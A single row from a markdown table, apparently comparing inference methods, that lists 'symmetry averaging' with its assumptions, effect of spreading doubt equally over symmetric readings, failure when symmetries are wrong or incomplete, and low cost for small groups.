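| Symmetry averaging | none | equal doubt among symmetric readings | wrong or incomplete symmetries | low for small groups |
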